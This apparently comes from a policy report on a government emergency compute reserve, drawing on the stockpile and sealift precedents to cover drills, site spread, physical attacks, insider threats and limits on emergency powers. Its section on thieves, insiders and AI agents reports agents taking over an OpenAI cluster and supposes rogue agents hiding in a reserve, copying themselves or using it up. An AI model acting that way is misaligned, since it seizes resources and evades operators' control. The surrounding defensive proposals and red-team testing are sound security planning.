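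Vetted hardware fits the CHEMPACK model more closely. A sealed crate of checked laptops, switches and servers could be kept in a large hospital, with a sensor that reports if anyone opens it. Clean computers have to be physically delivered to a hospital with no working network, so distance does matter for hardware.

### Masks, ventilators and ships

The US national stockpile distributed 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the government never substantially replaced them, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. The stockpile held about 13 million when COVID-19 began, Fortune (2020) reported. HHS placed its first bulk order on 12 March 2020, and large deliveries weren't due until the end of April.

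Distribution worked well. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that, between 11 and 24 March, staff shipped about 90 per cent of the stock that was useful against the virus. The problem was that the government had given priority to products that ordinary suppliers don't sell, such as treatments for anthrax and smallpox, and had assumed that hospitals could buy masks for themselves. An exercise in August 2019 predicted that foreign factories wouldn't meet demand in a pandemic, but the report came out in January 2020, too late for agencies to act on it.

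A compute reserve could make the same mistake with ordinary processors, storage drives and network switches, which are easy to buy until thousands of victims want them in the same week. An emergency also doesn't use up accelerators as it does masks, so there would be no visible shortage to pressure Congress into paying for replacements. The budget would have to include money from the start to replace a fifth of the hardware each year.

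In April 2020, while states were pleading for ventilators, 19 per cent of those in the federal stockpile were unavailable. It had 9,054 that it could send out and another 2,109 under maintenance, according to The Mining Journal's *States demand ventilators as feds ration limited supply* (2020). The New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020) reports that the maintenance contract had lapsed the previous summer and a dispute had delayed the next contractor. A compute reserve should keep its old repair contractor until the new one has started work, and it should publish the number of accelerators that work rather than the number it owns.

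The reserve sealift fleet is the closest precedent for a machine that has to start on demand. These government-owned cargo ships mostly wait in port, but would carry most of the Army's equipment in a major war. In September 2019, in its largest such test, the military ordered 33 of the 61 ships to start up at once. The military judged that only 40.7 per cent of the fleet was fully ready for a major operation, against a target of 85 per cent, according to Defense News (2019).

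Sal Mercogliano, a maritime historian, told the outlet that 22 of the 61 ships could not leave the dock or sail any real distance. That left 39, or 64 per cent. Of the 33 ships in the test, he counted nine with problems and three in a worse category. If those are 12 different ships, 21 of the 33 did well, which is also 64 per cent. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.7 per cent, which is probably how the military reached that figure.

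The test was too short to reveal the shortage of crew. The government counted 11,768 qualified mariners, 90 more than the reserve and commercial fleets needed, assuming they all volunteered. The head of the Maritime Administration, which manages many of the ships, said there were enough mariners to get the ships to sea, but he estimated a shortage of about 1,800 once the first crews needed relief four to six months later.

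Commanders had also been getting unreliable reports. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Surge Sealift Readiness Reporting* (2020) found that the Navy's sealift command had relied on contractors to report the condition of their own ships and hadn't checked what they reported. One ship stayed on the list of available ships for 99 days with a fault that should have ruled it out.

Repairs were slow even after the faults were found. The Navy had planned to extend the lives of 31 ships and buy about 26 used ones. By February 2025 it had extended the lives of six and bought seven, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), partly because work on old ships was becoming more expensive and typically didn't improve their readiness.

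### The drills a compute reserve needs

A reserve helps a defender only if the accelerators start, a suitable model runs on them, and the right people can log in. The displaced jobs must also be able to restart afterwards, or the owners will resist the next release. Each of these four steps needs its own drill.

| Drill | What to measure | Faults it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Timed start-up | Time until the promised number of accelerators accept work | Broken chips, absent operators, capacity that the provider has also promised to someone else |
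| Loading a current model | Time until a recently released model answers test questions correctly | Too little memory, an expired licence, missing keys |
| Admitting real users | Time until a hospital's own team gets a useful result from sample records | Lapsed logins, slow connections, unsigned agreements |
| Restoring displaced jobs | Hours of work lost, and time until every job is running again | Programs that never saved, saved files that won't load |

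The sealift arithmetic applies here. If each of the four steps works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four work only 66 per cent of the time. To meet the sealift fleet's 85 per cent target, each step would have to work about 96 per cent of the time.

One successful drill is weak evidence that a provider is reliable, because a provider that fails one call in five will still pass a single drill 80 per cent of the time. It has a 7 per cent chance of passing 12 in a row. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, a government needs 59 drills without a failure. With monthly drills, that would take almost five years at one site or three months at 20 sites. The calculation assumes that sites fail independently, so it would not hold if, for example, an expired licence stopped all of them on the same day.

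Frequent drills are affordable if most are short. A monthly two-hour drill on 500 accelerators at each of 20 sites would use 240,000 chip-hours a year, and one full-day drill on all 10,000 accelerators would use another 240,000. At the September price of a B200, these drills would cost about $3.2 million in total, or 1.6 per cent of the yearly cost of owning the reserve.

The monthly drills should be unannounced, and someone other than the custodian should schedule them and record the results, given what happened when ship contractors graded themselves. One drill a year should last long enough for the second and third shifts to take over, which the sealift test did not cover. A tabletop exercise like the pilot office's can reveal missing legal powers, but it can't detect hardware faults such as a dead network switch.

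### Physical attack

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres. AWS confirmed direct hits on two in the United Arab Emirates and damage to a third, in Bahrain, from a nearby explosion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Iran confirmed that it had targeted them. Its state media said the aim was to find out whether the sites supported US military and intelligence work, according to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). Any commercial data centre that hosts a military reserve would give an enemy the same reason to attack it, which is another argument for keeping military and civilian contracts apart.

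AWS divides each region into availability zones of one or more data centres, so that customers can carry on if one zone fails. The March strikes took two of the three zones in the UAE offline. In Bahrain, customers had a few weeks to leave before a second zone failed in April and took the whole region down. Most left in that time, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

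On 15 September AWS admitted that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). A compute reserve holds less irreplaceable data than a bank does, but it still needs its models, user list, keys and logs, so it should keep copies of them far away.

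How far apart reserve sites should be is a matter of judgement. *Gathering Clouds* (Herzinger, 2026) cites a Pentagon request for cloud services that requires data centres at least 400 miles apart on separate power grids. Herzinger argues that a single government-owned data centre is a fixed target with little redundancy, whereas a large commercial cloud can move work elsewhere. He works for Microsoft, which sells such a cloud, and acknowledges the interest. The Gulf strikes support his argument for distance more than his argument for commercial ownership, because the Amazon zones that failed together were close together, and a government could also place its own machines 400 miles apart.

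Spreading a reserve over more sites reduces the number of spare accelerators it needs. To keep 10,000 accelerators after losing any one site, a government needs 20,000 in total across two equal sites, 12,500 across five, or about 10,500 across 20. At $20,000 a year for each accelerator, the spares would cost $200 million, $50 million or $11 million a year. But every extra site needs guards and technicians, and a site with about 500 accelerators is too small to retrain a large model. Five sites would be sensible for a reserve that had to do some training, and 20 for one that only ran trained models.

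### Thieves, insiders and AI agents

A reserve that can run the best models has to store their weights, which foreign governments and criminals would like to steal. IFP recommends limiting how fast data can leave the site. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need almost 12 days to copy a one-terabyte model, which gives staff time to notice. The site can still send useful answers, since a megabyte holds roughly 250,000 tokens of text, as much as 250 accelerators would generate in a second at an illustrative rate of 1,000 tokens a second each.

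The limit doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a drive. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insider breaches were five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders, and notes that no general federal rule requires background checks for AI data centre workers. A reserve contract would therefore have to require these checks.

Two-person authorisation makes an insider's task harder because neither person can complete a dangerous step alone, and each uses a separate physical key or login. If one employee in 100 would help a thief, the chance that two chosen at random would both do so is one in 10,000. Colleagues who share a shift and a manager aren't independent, though, so it would be better to have one approver from the provider and one from the government. The rule should cover copying weights, adding users, changing logs and releasing thousands of accelerators.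 Applying it to the small local releases would remove the speed that makes them useful.

AI agents are a newer threat. An idle reserve would be an even easier place for them to hide than the OpenAI cluster that agents took over in July 2026, because no customer would complain that the machines were slow. An agent with a stolen login could run copies of itself there, or use up the reserve just before defenders needed it.

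The reserve would be safer if staff started and stopped machines over a separate control network that the models can't reach, and approved users with physical keys that an agent can't copy. The vault for weights should have no outside connection. The rest of the reserve needs some connection, because users such as hospitals have to send it records, but jobs there could be limited to addresses that the defender had listed in advance.

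Usage logs need the same protection. Each machine should send its entries to a separate computer that accepts new ones but never changes old ones, so an agent that controls the machine can't erase its history. Electricity use provides an independent check on the logs. By the earlier estimate, 500 accelerators need about a megawatt at full load, so if the logs show them idle while the site's meter shows an extra megawatt, either the logging is broken or an intruder is using the machines.

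IFP would have US intelligence agencies test all of this every quarter by attacking it, sometimes starting from an employee's real login. The testers should also give an AI agent an ordinary user's account and see how much of the reserve it can take.

### The misuse of emergency control

Critics of emergency powers worry that officials who can take over compute will use it against opponents or keep it after the danger has passed. A government that owns a reserve of 10,000 accelerators gains little power, since the largest companies have far more. The power to stop other people's computing jobs is more worrying, because an official who could clear any commercial data centre might cut off a newspaper, a rival party's campaign or an AI company that had refused a military contract. The last case is easy to imagine after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

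A US president recently used an emergency power for a purpose that Congress had rejected. In February 2019 Congress refused President Trump the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border. He declared a national emergency, vetoed Congress's resolution to end it, and later moved $3.6 billion from military construction projects to the wall.

Automatic expiry is a partial remedy. Under American law a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, yet the one over Iran has lasted for decades. The limit has had little effect because the person who benefits from the power can also extend it. A minister might instead be allowed to release compute for up to 30 days, after which only a vote of the legislature could extend the release. The executive couldn't use a veto to prolong it, because the release would end unless the legislature acted.

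The law could also cap the share of any provider's accelerators that the government may take without such a vote, for instance at 10 per cent. It should ban using the reserve to watch the government's own citizens, and let customers who lose their machines claim compensation in court. These checks would not slow the first hours of a response, because they apply to the size and length of a release, not its start.

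Legislators can't judge a renewal without knowing how the machines have been used. The custodian should publish monthly totals of chip-hours, users and purposes, including for months with no emergency, so that any quiet diversion to ordinary government work would be visible. It could withhold the name of a hospital under attack until the danger had passed, and give secret details to a legislative committee. An auditor that reports to the legislature, such as the GAO, should receive its own copy of the logs directly from the machines, because a custodian that had misused the reserve would have reason to edit them.

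Whether a deadline is kept depends partly on who owns the machines. When a contracted release expires, the provider wants its machines back for paying customers and will complain if the government keeps them. With a government-owned reserve, no one except perhaps the government's own researchers is waiting for the machines, so keeping to the deadline depends much more on the auditor.
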